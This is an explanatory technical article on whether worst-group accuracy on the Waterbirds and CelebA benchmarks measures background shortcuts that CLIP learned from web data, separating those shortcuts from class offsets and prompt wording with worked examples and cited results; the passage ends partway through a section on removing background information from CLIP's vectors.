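# Whether Waterbirds, CelebA and similar benchmarks test the shortcuts CLIP learned from web data

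## What are CLIP, shortcuts and worst-group benchmarks?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a kind of neural network that relates images to text. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector, and training on captioned images from the web teaches them to give an image and its caption similar vectors. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in 2021, and the name now also covers similar later models, such as OpenCLIP and SigLIP. These models are attractive mainly because a user can sort images into new classes by typing the class names.

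Any image classifier can make mistakes by relying on a shortcut, also called a spurious feature. This is a feature that the model uses to decide because it often appears with a class in the training data, even though it does not define the class. For example, a classifier that labels a gull a landbird because there are trees behind it is using the background as a shortcut. Waterbirds and CelebA became standard datasets for testing whether classifiers rely on shortcuts. Both tests were designed for classifiers first trained on a small, lopsided dataset. Researchers also use them to test CLIP, but CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of web images, so it is unclear whether a low score reflects a shortcut it learned from the web.

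### Training on image-caption pairs

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, first tried to train a network to predict the exact words of each image's caption, and found this slow. They switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch of N to its caption. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the caption's vector) of the N correct pairs and lowers it for the N² − N incorrect ones.

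Write $v_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $u_j$ for the vector of caption $j$, both scaled to length 1, and let $s_{ij} = v_i \cdot u_j / \tau$, where the "temperature" $\tau$ is a number that the model learns along with everything else. The loss is then

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first term rewards picking the right caption for image $i$ out of all the captions in the batch, and the second rewards picking the right image for caption $i$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image has one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The loss doesn't distinguish a bird from the water behind it, so the model can lower the loss by using anything in the picture that helps to single out the caption.

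CLIP was pretrained, or first trained, on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. Radford and colleagues searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, a list that started with every word occurring at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They kept up to 20,000 pairs per query to roughly balance the data. OpenAI released the models but not the data, so nobody outside the company can count how often the ducks in it appear on water.

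Most people who train their own CLIP models therefore use data from LAION, a non-profit group (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) released an open dataset of the same size as OpenAI's. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) released 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion are in English (the part known as LAION-2B). Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues collected images with alt-text, the description a page supplies in case the image cannot load, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They dropped texts of fewer than five characters and image files under 5 KB. Then they scored the remaining pairs with one of OpenAI's CLIP models and removed every English pair with a cosine similarity below 0.28. This last filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

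The captions that pass the filter are whatever text the web pages carried. Schuhmann and colleagues give the example "sun snow dog". The filter also means that an older CLIP model helped select the data for newer ones. If the older model already matched the word "duck" more strongly to ducks on water, such pairs would have passed more easily. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate that LAION-5B contains 700 million duplicate images. Some later datasets, such as DataComp and DFN, are curated, meaning that their makers filtered or balanced the web pairs more strictly for quality.

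### Zero-shot classification

To classify an image $x$ with CLIP, a user writes one description per class, for instance "A photo of a waterbird." and "A photo of a landbird." The text encoder turns each description into a vector $u_c$, the image encoder turns the image into a vector $v$, and the predicted class is the one with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \frac{v \cdot u_c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert u_c\rVert}$$

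Radford and colleagues also divide the similarities by the temperature and convert them to probabilities, but this does not change which class scores highest. Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a labelled collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million training images. That matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on all of them.

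Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" for tests on datasets the model was not trained on. This is a weaker sense than in older work, where the term meant recognising kinds of object that were absent from training. CLIP was surely trained on many pictures of gulls with the word "gull" in the caption, but it was not trained on the benchmark's labelled images, leaving aside contamination (the presence of test images, or near copies of them, in the pretraining data).

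The wording of the descriptions affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that putting "A photo of a" in front of the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and that combining 80 different templates added another 3.5. A zero-shot classifier can also have a class offset, because it lacks the training step in which an ordinary classifier adjusts the balance between its classes. A class offset is a general tendency to prefer one class name over another, whatever the background or other shortcut.

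### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A model that relies on a shortcut can still have a high average score, because the shortcut usually works. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, dealt with this by splitting the data into groups. A group consists of the images that share one class $y$ and one value $a$ of the suspected shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For a classifier $f$, a set of groups $\mathcal{G}$ and the test images $D_g$ of each group, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) uses what amounts to this formula:

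$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

The within-class gap is a different quantity. It is the difference in accuracy between two groups of the same class that differ in the suspected shortcut:

$$\Delta_y = \mathrm{Acc}(y, a) - \mathrm{Acc}(y, a')$$

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP, tested zero-shot on Waterbirds, correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, it was correct on 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Worst-group accuracy is therefore 70.1%, while the within-class gap is 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 points for landbirds. The gap measures how much accuracy changes with the background within one class, whereas worst-group accuracy can also be low because the model does worse on one class regardless of background.

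### How Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds

To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues started from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a collection of bird photographs annotated with each bird's species and exact outline. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, pelicans, mallards and grebes, as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. Then they cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

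In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. There are 4,795 training images, and only 56 of them show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half of each class is on water and half on land. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the sizes of all the groups, for Waterbirds and for the CelebA task described below:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
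| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

Papers differ slightly on the group sizes. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) gives 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues state only the total (4,795) and the size of the smallest group (56). Both versions match those figures and fit the 95% rule. They differ by twelve images, as you would expect if twelve birds had a different class label in the two copies of the data. The difference is too small to matter for any result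 on worst-group accuracy.

When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy on Waterbirds, they weight each group by its share of the training set, so birds on the matching background count for 95% of the score. A plain average over the test set would give landbirds most of the weight, because they outnumber waterbirds there by about 3.5 to 1. For the four CLIP accuracies above, the plain average is about 91% and the average with training-set weights is about 96%. Those weights make sense for a classifier trained on that split, but zero-shot CLIP never used that training data.

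### The CelebA task

CelebA contains about 200,000 portraits of celebrities, labeled for 40 attributes. From these attributes, Sagawa and colleagues chose blond hair as the class to predict and gender as the suspected shortcut. The training set has 162,770 images, of which 1,387 show blond men. Over 94% of the blond people in it are women (*Project-Probe-Aggregate*, 2025).

The correlation is more one-sided than it looks from that percentage. Only 2% of the men in CelebA are blond, but most of the women aren't blond either (about 24% are), and people who are not blond are split almost evenly between men and women (48% are men). So the shortcut available to a classifier is mostly "men are not blond", and it hurts blond men.

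CelebA's images are ordinary photographs rather than composites. Sagawa and colleagues kept the official test split, in which 93% of the blond people are women, so only scoring each group separately removes the correlation between hair color and gender. The worst group, blond men, has just 180 test images, so a single photograph moves its score by more than half a point. At an accuracy around 75%, the sampling error is roughly six points in either direction, so a difference of two or three points between methods does not mean much on its own.

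### Why the training set mattered

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each biased training set until it fitted nearly every image, as part of a comparison of training methods. It reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds test set, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA.

They also trained with group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. With a strong penalty on large weights, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached 21.3% and 37.8%. Both methods used the same network and images, so the difference must come from how each handled the correlation in the training split.

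This design suits its purpose because the experimenters know how strong the correlation is, having created it in Waterbirds and measured it in CelebA. They train a model on data with that correlation and then test it where the correlation no longer helps, so the benchmark supplies both the bias and the test. The ResNet-50 started from pretrained weights, so some of the bias may have come from elsewhere, but the large effect of the training method suggests that most of it came from the benchmark's training split.

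Zero-shot CLIP never trains on the 4,795 composites, so the 95% figure doesn't describe its training data. If it does badly on waterbirds on land, the cause must be something else, such as web photographs in which ducks usually appear with ponds, the odd look of a pasted bird, or the rarity of the word "landbird". Only the first would be a shortcut of the kind the benchmark was meant to detect, and we can't tell from the score alone which cause is responsible.

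*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) raises a related objection. It argues that most existing test sets target the shortcuts of models trained on ImageNet, which may not be the shortcuts in data such as LAION, and it introduces CounterAnimal, a test set built from CLIP's own errors. The paper mainly criticizes variants of ImageNet. Waterbirds and CelebA do not come from ImageNet, so the objection does not automatically apply to them. They are "ImageNet-era" benchmarks only in the looser sense that their designers had in mind models that train or fine-tune on a labelled dataset.

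### Current use with zero-shot models

The original logic still holds for models trained on the biased split. Holstege and colleagues (2026) use both datasets this way to study linear classifiers fitted on a frozen network's features. But the two datasets are also common in work that doesn't train on the biased split.

Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, test their method on exactly these two. The method finds the bird or the hair in an image, then alters the rest of the image until it is equally similar to both class descriptions. With OpenAI's ViT-L/14 (a large image encoder that cuts the picture into patches 14 pixels wide), worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 71.6% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.6% on CelebA. Wu and Cai also gave CLIP the non-target regions alone, for 1,500 images, and found that these tended to favour the same class as the full image. That is decent evidence that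 backgrounds sway CLIP on the composites, though it leaves open where the tendency came from. (They explain a small loss of average accuracy on CelebA by saying that blond women make up 49% of the test set. By the group sizes above it is 12%, and 49% is the share of women who are not blond.)

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses Waterbirds as its worked example. It links the fact that waterbirds on water are much more common in the dataset than waterbirds on land to where the two groups lie among CLIP's image vectors, with common cases near the centre and rare ones further out. The frequencies in Waterbirds can affect where the centre of that dataset lies, but they cannot have shaped CLIP's encoder, which was not trained on it. Explaining the encoder's behaviour would require the frequencies in the pretraining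 data.

*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does point to the pretraining data. It cites earlier work for the example of a CLIP model that associates landbirds with land because the two often occur together in that data. Its method chooses, for each image, the description templates that best separate the classes, and is tested on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets. Before any correction, it reports a worst-group accuracy of 27.6% on Waterbirds for zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-L/14 encoder. Wu and Cai report 45.3% for an encoder of the same name, and the 2022 result for OpenAI's CLIP was 70.1%. Zero-shot classifiers aren't trained on the benchmark, which leaves choices such as the exact model weights and the wording of the class descriptions to explain the differences.

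## What does zero-shot worst-group accuracy measure?

At least four things can lower a zero-shot model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and the score mixes them together.

The shortcut at issue is treating water as evidence for a waterbird, which CLIP may have learned from web photographs. CLIP may also have a class offset towards "landbird", or represent the class names poorly. People who caption photographs write "robin" or "sparrow", and probably very rarely "landbird". *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) illustrates this kind of weakness, a lack of fine-grained knowledge about the task, with zero-shot CLIP on Waterbirds.

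The images in one group may also be harder to classify. A dark cormorant stands out less against a bamboo forest than against open sea. Some background scenes also contain birds of their own, and a real gull behind a pasted sparrow makes "landbird" a doubtful label. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, rebuilt the dataset without such scenes for this reason.

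### An illustration with invented numbers

Let the margin $m$ be the image's similarity to the waterbird description minus its similarity to the landbird description. The model answers "waterbird" when $m$ is above zero. Suppose that

$$m = \beta_{\text{class}}\,y + \beta_{\text{bg}}\,a - \delta + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and $a$ is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The offset $\delta$ biases predictions against waterbirds, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is $\Phi(\beta_{\text{class}} - \beta_{\text{bg}} - \delta)$ for waterbirds on land and $\Phi(\beta_{\text{class}} - \beta_{\text{bg}} + \delta)$ for landbirds on water, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the background matches the bird, $\beta_{\text{bg}}$ raises accuracy instead of lowering it.

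The table gives the accuracies for four invented models. The three numbers after each name are the class effect, the background effect and the offset.

| Invented model | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background effect, no offset (1, 0.5, 0) | 69% | 93% | 69% | 93% |
| Background effect and offset (1, 0.5, 0.8) | 38% | 76% | 90% | 99% |
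| Offset, no background effect (1, 0, 1.3) | 38% | 38% | 99% | 99% |
| Vague class names (0.2, 0.5, 0) | 38% | 76% | 38% | 76% |

Three of the models have a worst-group accuracy of 38%, and one of them does not use the background at all. Adding an offset of 0.8 lowers worst-group accuracy from 69% to 38% without changing how much the background affects the predictions.

The within-class gap is a better measure of the background effect. For waterbirds, it is 38 points in the model with a background effect and an offset, and zero in the model with only an offset. But the gap also depends on the offset, so a small gap doesn't always mean a small background effect. A background effect of 0.5 gives a gap of 24 points with no offset and 38 points with an offset of 0.8. With an offset of 3, the gap shrinks to 6 points because the model gets nearly every waterbird wrong on either background.

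Distinguishing an offset from vague class names also requires all four accuracies. The model with an offset and the model with vague names both score 38% and 76% on the two waterbird groups, and differ only on landbirds.

Hard images alone would not produce a score of 38%. Without an offset or a misleading background, a model that can't identify the bird would guess between the two classes at random, so accuracy should not fall much below 50%. Difficulty can still make the other causes worse, since such a model has little to use besides the background and its bias toward one class name.

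Papers on zero-shot CLIP often use "gap" for a different quantity, average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues use it this way, as do Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023) in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*. With the group sizes of the Waterbirds test set, this gap is 48 points for the invented model with a background effect and an offset, and 47 points for the one with only an offset, so it barely distinguishes them.

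### Evidence that the background matters

Removing the background is the best way to test whether CLIP uses it. Dai and Joshi (2024) did this in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, using the bird outlines that come with the dataset. They ran zero-shot classification before and after the removal, with the prompts "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird". Accuracy rose for both mismatched groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. It fell for waterbirds on water in all three architectures tested, and changed relatively little for landbirds on land.

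The results for the two groups of waterbirds moved in opposite directions, so an offset cannot explain the change. Erasing the background might well shift the model's general bias toward one word, but that would move the results for both groups in the same direction.

Dai and Joshi also conclude that the model relies more on the background for waterbirds on water than for landbirds on land. This does not follow, because a background effect of the same size in every group would also produce the pattern they found. If we set that effect to zero in the invented model with an offset of 0.8, accuracy falls from 76% to 58% for waterbirds on water. It falls only from 99% to 96% for landbirds on land, because they start so far from the threshold. Accuracy rises from 38% to 58% for waterbirds on land and from 90% to 96% for landbirds on water.

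Two other groups removed background information from CLIP's image vectors rather than from the pictures. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, split the vectors of a ViT-B/32 model into 50 components, identified the ones that tracked the background, and rebuilt the vectors without them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the vectors with all 50 components gave 39.0%, so the gain came from leaving out the background. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi picked the ten components of each model that responded to location but not to the bird, and replaced each with its average value over the dataset. Worst-group accuracy on their cleaned version of Waterbirds rose in every model they tried, so stray birds in the scenes did not account for all of the worst-group errors.

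Published numbers sometimes allow a rough check even without the four group accuracies. Adila and colleagues report an average accuracy of 88.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 27.3% for CLIP with a ViT-L/14 encoder. They give the size of the worst group as 642 images, which fits waterbirds on land. If the average counts all 5,794 test images equally, the model made about 655 mistakes, 467 of them in that group. Even if the other 188 were all on images of waterbirds on water, accuracy there would still be 71%, so the within-class gap is at least 43 points. If the average uses training-set weights instead, the same reasoning gives a gap of at least 25 points.

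### How far the wording moves the score

The background effect is real, but worst-group accuracy is a poor measure of its size, partly because the score changes a lot with the wording of the prompt. The table shows results for ViT-L/14 from three papers. All three cite OpenAI's CLIP, so they presumably used the same weights.

| Class descriptions | Worst-group accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "a landbird", "a waterbird" | 27.3% | Adila and colleagues |
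| "an image of landbird", "an image of waterbird" | 27.6% | Ye and colleagues |
| "a photo of a landbird", "a photo of a waterbird" | 31.9% | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues |
| Average over 80 templates | 33.3% | Ye and colleagues |
| One random template of the 80 (mean of three runs) | 39.6% | Ye and colleagues |
| A template chosen for each image | 47.8% | Ye and colleagues |
| Descriptions that name the background, such as "waterbird with land background" | 10.4% | Adila and colleagues |

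The top two rows may be the same experiment. Ye and colleagues write that they followed the prompts of Adila and colleagues, but the prompts they quote are worded differently, and the two scores differ by about two images out of 642. The other differences in the table are much too large to be chance. With the same model and images, ordinary-looking prompt wordings give scores from 27% to 40%, and choosing a template separately for each image gives 48%.

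Average accuracies are hard to compare across these papers. Ye and colleagues report an average of 93.2% for the 80 templates, but their worst-group accuracy of 33.3% implies at least 428 mistakes. That is 7.4% of the test set, so accuracy over the whole set could not exceed 92.6%. Either they weighted the groups differently when averaging, or one of the numbers is wrong.

In the last row of the table, the model compares each image with four descriptions, one for each combination of bird and background, and its answer is the bird in the best-matching one. This cut worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 to 10.4%, even though the model no longer had to choose between the bird and the scene. One possible reason is that "landbird with land background" contains "land" twice, so any picture of a forest matches it well. The same change raised the score for the smaller ViT-B/32 from 27.9% to 43.5%, but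 lowered it from 50.3% to 5.8% for ALIGN, a similar model from Google.

For ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues' method most often chose the template "a bright photo of a [class]", followed by "a photo of a dirty [class]". They suggest that "bright" helps because it is unrelated to backgrounds. I don't give that explanation much weight, since most of the other 79 templates don't mention backgrounds either.

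*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) describes a similar experiment, with templates of the form "a photo of a [class] in the [keyword]" averaged over several keywords. Keywords such as "ocean" raised both worst-group and average accuracy, while keywords such as "bird" lowered worst-group accuracy. The word "bird" doesn't describe the scene, so greater reliance on backgrounds can hardly explain the drop.

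Methods meant to correct for the shortcut can be just as sensitive to prompt wording. PerceptionCLIP first infers the background and then classifies the object given that background. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested it on ViT-B/32 and got a worst-group accuracy of 23.4% when they described the background with the bare label, and 59.8% when they put the words "A photo with a spurious feature" before the label.

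The task has no agreed wording. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023), for example, uses "This is a picture of a landbird." *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* departs further from the usual procedure, both for its own model and for the CLIP baseline. It uses a list of labels for each class instead of one phrase, compares them with each location in the image, and ignores the locations that look most like background. Discarding much of the background before classifying the bird should improve accuracy on mismatched backgrounds, so the paper's CLIP results are weak evidence of how CLIP performs in ordinary zero-shot classification.

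### How much of the score is a class offset?

A simple correction gives an idea of the size of the offset. Write $u_w$ and $u_l$ for the vectors of the two descriptions, $v$ for the image vector and $\mu$ for the average image vector. The margin is $m = v \cdot (u_w - u_l)$. Subtracting $\mu$ from every image vector changes it to

$$(v - \mu)\cdot(u_w - u_l) = m - \mu\cdot(u_w - u_l)$$

The last term is the same for every image, so apart from any rescaling of the vectors, centring them only moves the threshold until the average image scores the same for both words. Centring uses no information about which images show water.

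Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tried this as a baseline, centring both the image and the text vectors. This change, which is close to a constant shift, raised worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 by about 22 points, from 31.9% to 53.7%. The gains were smaller for ViT-B/32 (41.4% to 47.2%) and a ResNet-50 version of CLIP (35.4% to 45.8%).

Average accuracy for ViT-L/14 fell from 83.7% to 75.9%, perhaps because the shift was too large. More than three quarters of Waterbirds images show landbirds, so an unbiased model should lean towards "landbird" on average, and centring removes this justified lean along with the offset. A threshold set on equal numbers of both classes might therefore do even better. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how the individual groups lie among the image vectors, which a single shift can't correct.

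CLIP can score other names above the correct one even when nobody suspects a shortcut. In one many-class test in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023), CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder reached 60% to 64% accuracy overall, but the five worst classes stayed at 0% under all nine ways of writing or combining the descriptions, including weighted combinations of many prompts. A class scores 0% when some other name scores higher than the correct one on every image in that class. The cause could be an offset or a name that CLIP doesn't understand.

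Language models are similarly biased toward certain labels when they classify text zero-shot. Adila and colleagues tried a published calibration method on several of these tasks. On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, it raised the worst-group accuracy of a classifier built on the language model BERT from 0% to 15.8%. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, it raised the average accuracy of another model, Ada, from 56.2% to 73.3% but lowered its worst-group accuracy from 43.2% to 31.2%. Correcting a model's label bias can evidently raise or lower worst-group accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

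### Telling the model what a waterbird is

If vague class names were the main problem, a definition should fix it. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) tested a definition in an appendix to *SpurLens*, a paper mostly about discovering unknown shortcuts. They used multimodal large language models, which take an image and a question as input and answer in text. In the prompt, they defined a waterbird as a seabird or waterfowl, listed the kinds that count (albatross, gull, pelican, mallard, grebe and so on), and asked whether the image contained one.

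| Model | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81.4% | 94.6% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA | 13.2% | 59.3% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama | 79.9% | 94.3% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

All three models did better on matching backgrounds in both classes, even when given the definition. Hosseini and colleagues take this as a clear sign of remaining spurious correlations. They also warn that the composites' artificial look may hurt the models' performance, and that a balanced test set is suited to models trained on a biased one. In their main text they go further and say that Waterbirds and CelebA fail to challenge models like these three in a zero-shot setting. Their own Waterbirds results, with worst-group accuracies of 13% and 39%, hardly support this.

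The experiment has no run without the definition, so we can't tell how much the definition helped. It also doesn't include CLIP. The results still make it less likely that vocabulary alone explains the gaps. A model could have learned that grebes count as waterbirds and still fail to recognise a grebe.

The table also shows clear signs of offsets. LLaVA tends to answer "no", and misses 41% of waterbirds even when they are on water. Llama tends to answer "yes", and reports a waterbird in 29% of the pictures of landbirds on land. As a result, LLaVA's worst group is waterbirds on land, while Llama's is landbirds on water.

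These offsets also distort the within-class gaps. For landbirds the gap is 22 points for LLaVA and 32 for Llama, so LLaVA looks less affected by the background. We can undo the distortion if we assume, as in the invented example, that the margins have Gaussian noise of equal size in each group. The inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ then turns each accuracy into a distance from the threshold in standard deviations, and the difference between two groups of one class is twice the background effect, whatever the offset. For landbirds this difference is about 2.1 for LLaVA and 0.8 for Llama, so LLaVA now looks more affected. The LLaVA value is rough because accuracies near 100%, here 99.8%, are hard to convert reliably. For waterbirds, where that problem doesn't arise, the difference is 1.4 for LLaVA and 0.7 for Llama.

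### Why the score is still useful

Someone who wants to use a classifier may not care whether its errors come from a web shortcut, an offset or an odd word. If it misses 70% of the waterbirds that stand on land, worst-group accuracy shows that failure, and average accuracy would hide it. Worst-group accuracy can therefore measure harm to one group even when we don't know the cause.

I think this is right, with a few limits. The score measures the harm under one wording of the prompt, and a user who types something else gets a different classifier. It also measures harm on composite images, half of which show the bird against the wrong background, and few real collections of bird photographs look like that. To fix the problem, the user also needs to know its cause. If the cause is an offset, moving the threshold would fix it and takes almost no effort. If the cause is a vague class name, listing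 species instead of writing "landbird" might fix it. If the model really uses the background as evidence, neither change will be enough, and the user needs a different model or a method that removes the background.

### What a better report would contain

Researchers already compute most of the missing results, so reporting them would take little effort. A paper that tests a zero-shot model on Waterbirds should report the accuracy of all four groups and the within-class gap for each class. It should report these for several prompt wordings fixed in advance, and include the exact wordings and the spread of the results. Otherwise a new method can seem to beat the baseline by ten points when only the prompt template changed.

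It should also include a measure that does not depend on the threshold. One candidate is the probability that a random waterbird on water gets a higher margin than a random waterbird on land:

$$P(m_{\text{water}} > m_{\text{land}})$$

An offset adds the same amount to both margins, so it cancels out. A probability of 50% means the background makes no difference to the ranking. In the invented example, the probability is 50% for the model with only an offset and 76% for the other three, which all have the same background effect of 0.5.

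A user can check whether moving the threshold could help with a similar comparison across classes, the probability that a random waterbird on land gets a higher margin than a random landbird on water. This probability is 92% for the invented model with only an offset, so a new threshold would largely fix the problem. It is 34% for the model with vague class names, so no threshold would give high accuracy on both groups.

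## Does Waterbirds test a correlation found in web images?

Sagawa and colleagues based Waterbirds on a real link between waterbirds and water. Ducks swim and gulls follow the coast, so photographs of them usually include some water. A model trained on captioned web photographs could therefore learn the same shortcut as a model trained on the Waterbirds training split. In that case, the benchmark would happen to test a web shortcut, even in a model that never saw the split.

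### Accuracy in the four groups

The main evidence for this is the within-class gap, which a class offset alone can't produce. The table gives zero-shot accuracies for six models.

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, 2022 test | 88.3% | 70.1% | 99.1% | 90.5% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ResNet-50 | 91.6% | 59.0% | 93.4% | 44.9% |
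| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images | 55.6% | 34.0% | 99.3% | 90.2% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16, cleaned Waterbirds | 92.0% | 50.7% | 94.8% | 53.4% |
| CLIP trained on 12 million pairs | 80.2% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| CLIPpy, trained on the same 12 million pairs | 76.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% | 80.0% |

The first row and the last two come from *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*. The ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 results come from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023), and the OpenCLIP row comes from Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi.

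Every model does better on the matching background in both classes, though for CLIPpy the difference is small. Worst-group accuracy can mislead about how much a model depends on the background. Of the two models that Yang and colleagues tested, ViT-L/14 has lower worst-group accuracy than ResNet-50 (34.0% against 44.9%), but its accuracy differs less between backgrounds (by 22 points against 33 for waterbirds, and 9 against 49 for landbirds). Converting the accuracies to distances from the threshold, as with the multimodal language models above, also gives ViT-L/14 the smaller gaps. Its low worst-group accuracy comes mostly from a class offset towards "landbird", which makes it miss 44% of waterbirds even on water.

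The gaps might instead come from the word "waterbird", which contains "water" and so might match a picture of a lake whatever CLIP learned about ducks. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* partly tests this explanation, because it describes the classes with lists of species such as "Brandt Cormorant" and "Mallard". The CLIP model trained on 12 million pairs still had gaps of 32 and 33 points with those lists. Nothing in the word "mallard" suggests a lake, so the association probably came from captioned photographs. This is the best evidence here that Waterbirds detects a correlation from the web.

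CLIPpy learned from the same 12 million pairs, but its gaps are only 2 and 4 points, so the size of the gap must depend on more than the correlation in the data. CLIPpy started from encoders pretrained in other ways, and it builds the image vector from the strongest response at any location instead of using a single summary token. The scoring procedure may also favor CLIPpy, because it ignores locations that look like background, and CLIPpy is much better than ordinary CLIP at locating objects.

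### Removing the background from CLIP's vectors

The previous section showed that removing background information from CLIP's vectors can raise worst-group accuracy. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) offers an explanation, which is that CLIP's vector for an image is roughly the sum of a vector for the object and a vector for the scene. Zaazou and Thomas made 300,000 composites by pasting objects onto random scenes, then compared each composite's vector with the sum of the vectors of its object and scene. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, against 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP's image vectors all lie in a narrow cone, which itself raises these similarities, so the differences between models are more informative than the exact values.

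If the vectors do add up in this way, the margin from the invented example splits into two parts. With $d = u_w - u_l$, the difference between the vectors of the two class descriptions,

$$m \approx v_{\text{bird}}\cdot d + v_{\text{scene}}\cdot d$$

The scene changes the answer only through the second term. Additivity alone isn't harmful, because a model could represent the lake clearly without using it as evidence for a waterbird. SigLIP 2 is more additive than CLIP, yet the two have almost the same worst-group accuracy before any correction.

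Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, looked for the parts of the encoder that supply the scene term. CLIP's transformer encoders build the image vector largely by adding up the outputs of attention heads, which each gather information from across the picture. For each head in the last four layers, the researchers searched 3,498 sentences for the ones that best accounted for the variation in its output. Some heads responded mostly to places, and the researchers replaced the output of every head they had labelled as tracking location with its average value.

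| Source | Model | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandelsman and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 57.5% |
| Gandelsman and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Gandelsman and colleagues | ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | ViT-B/16, cleaned images | 50.7% | 74.4% |
| Zaazou and Thomas | ViT-B/16 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Zaazou and Thomas | SigLIP 2 | 50.9% | 59.1% |

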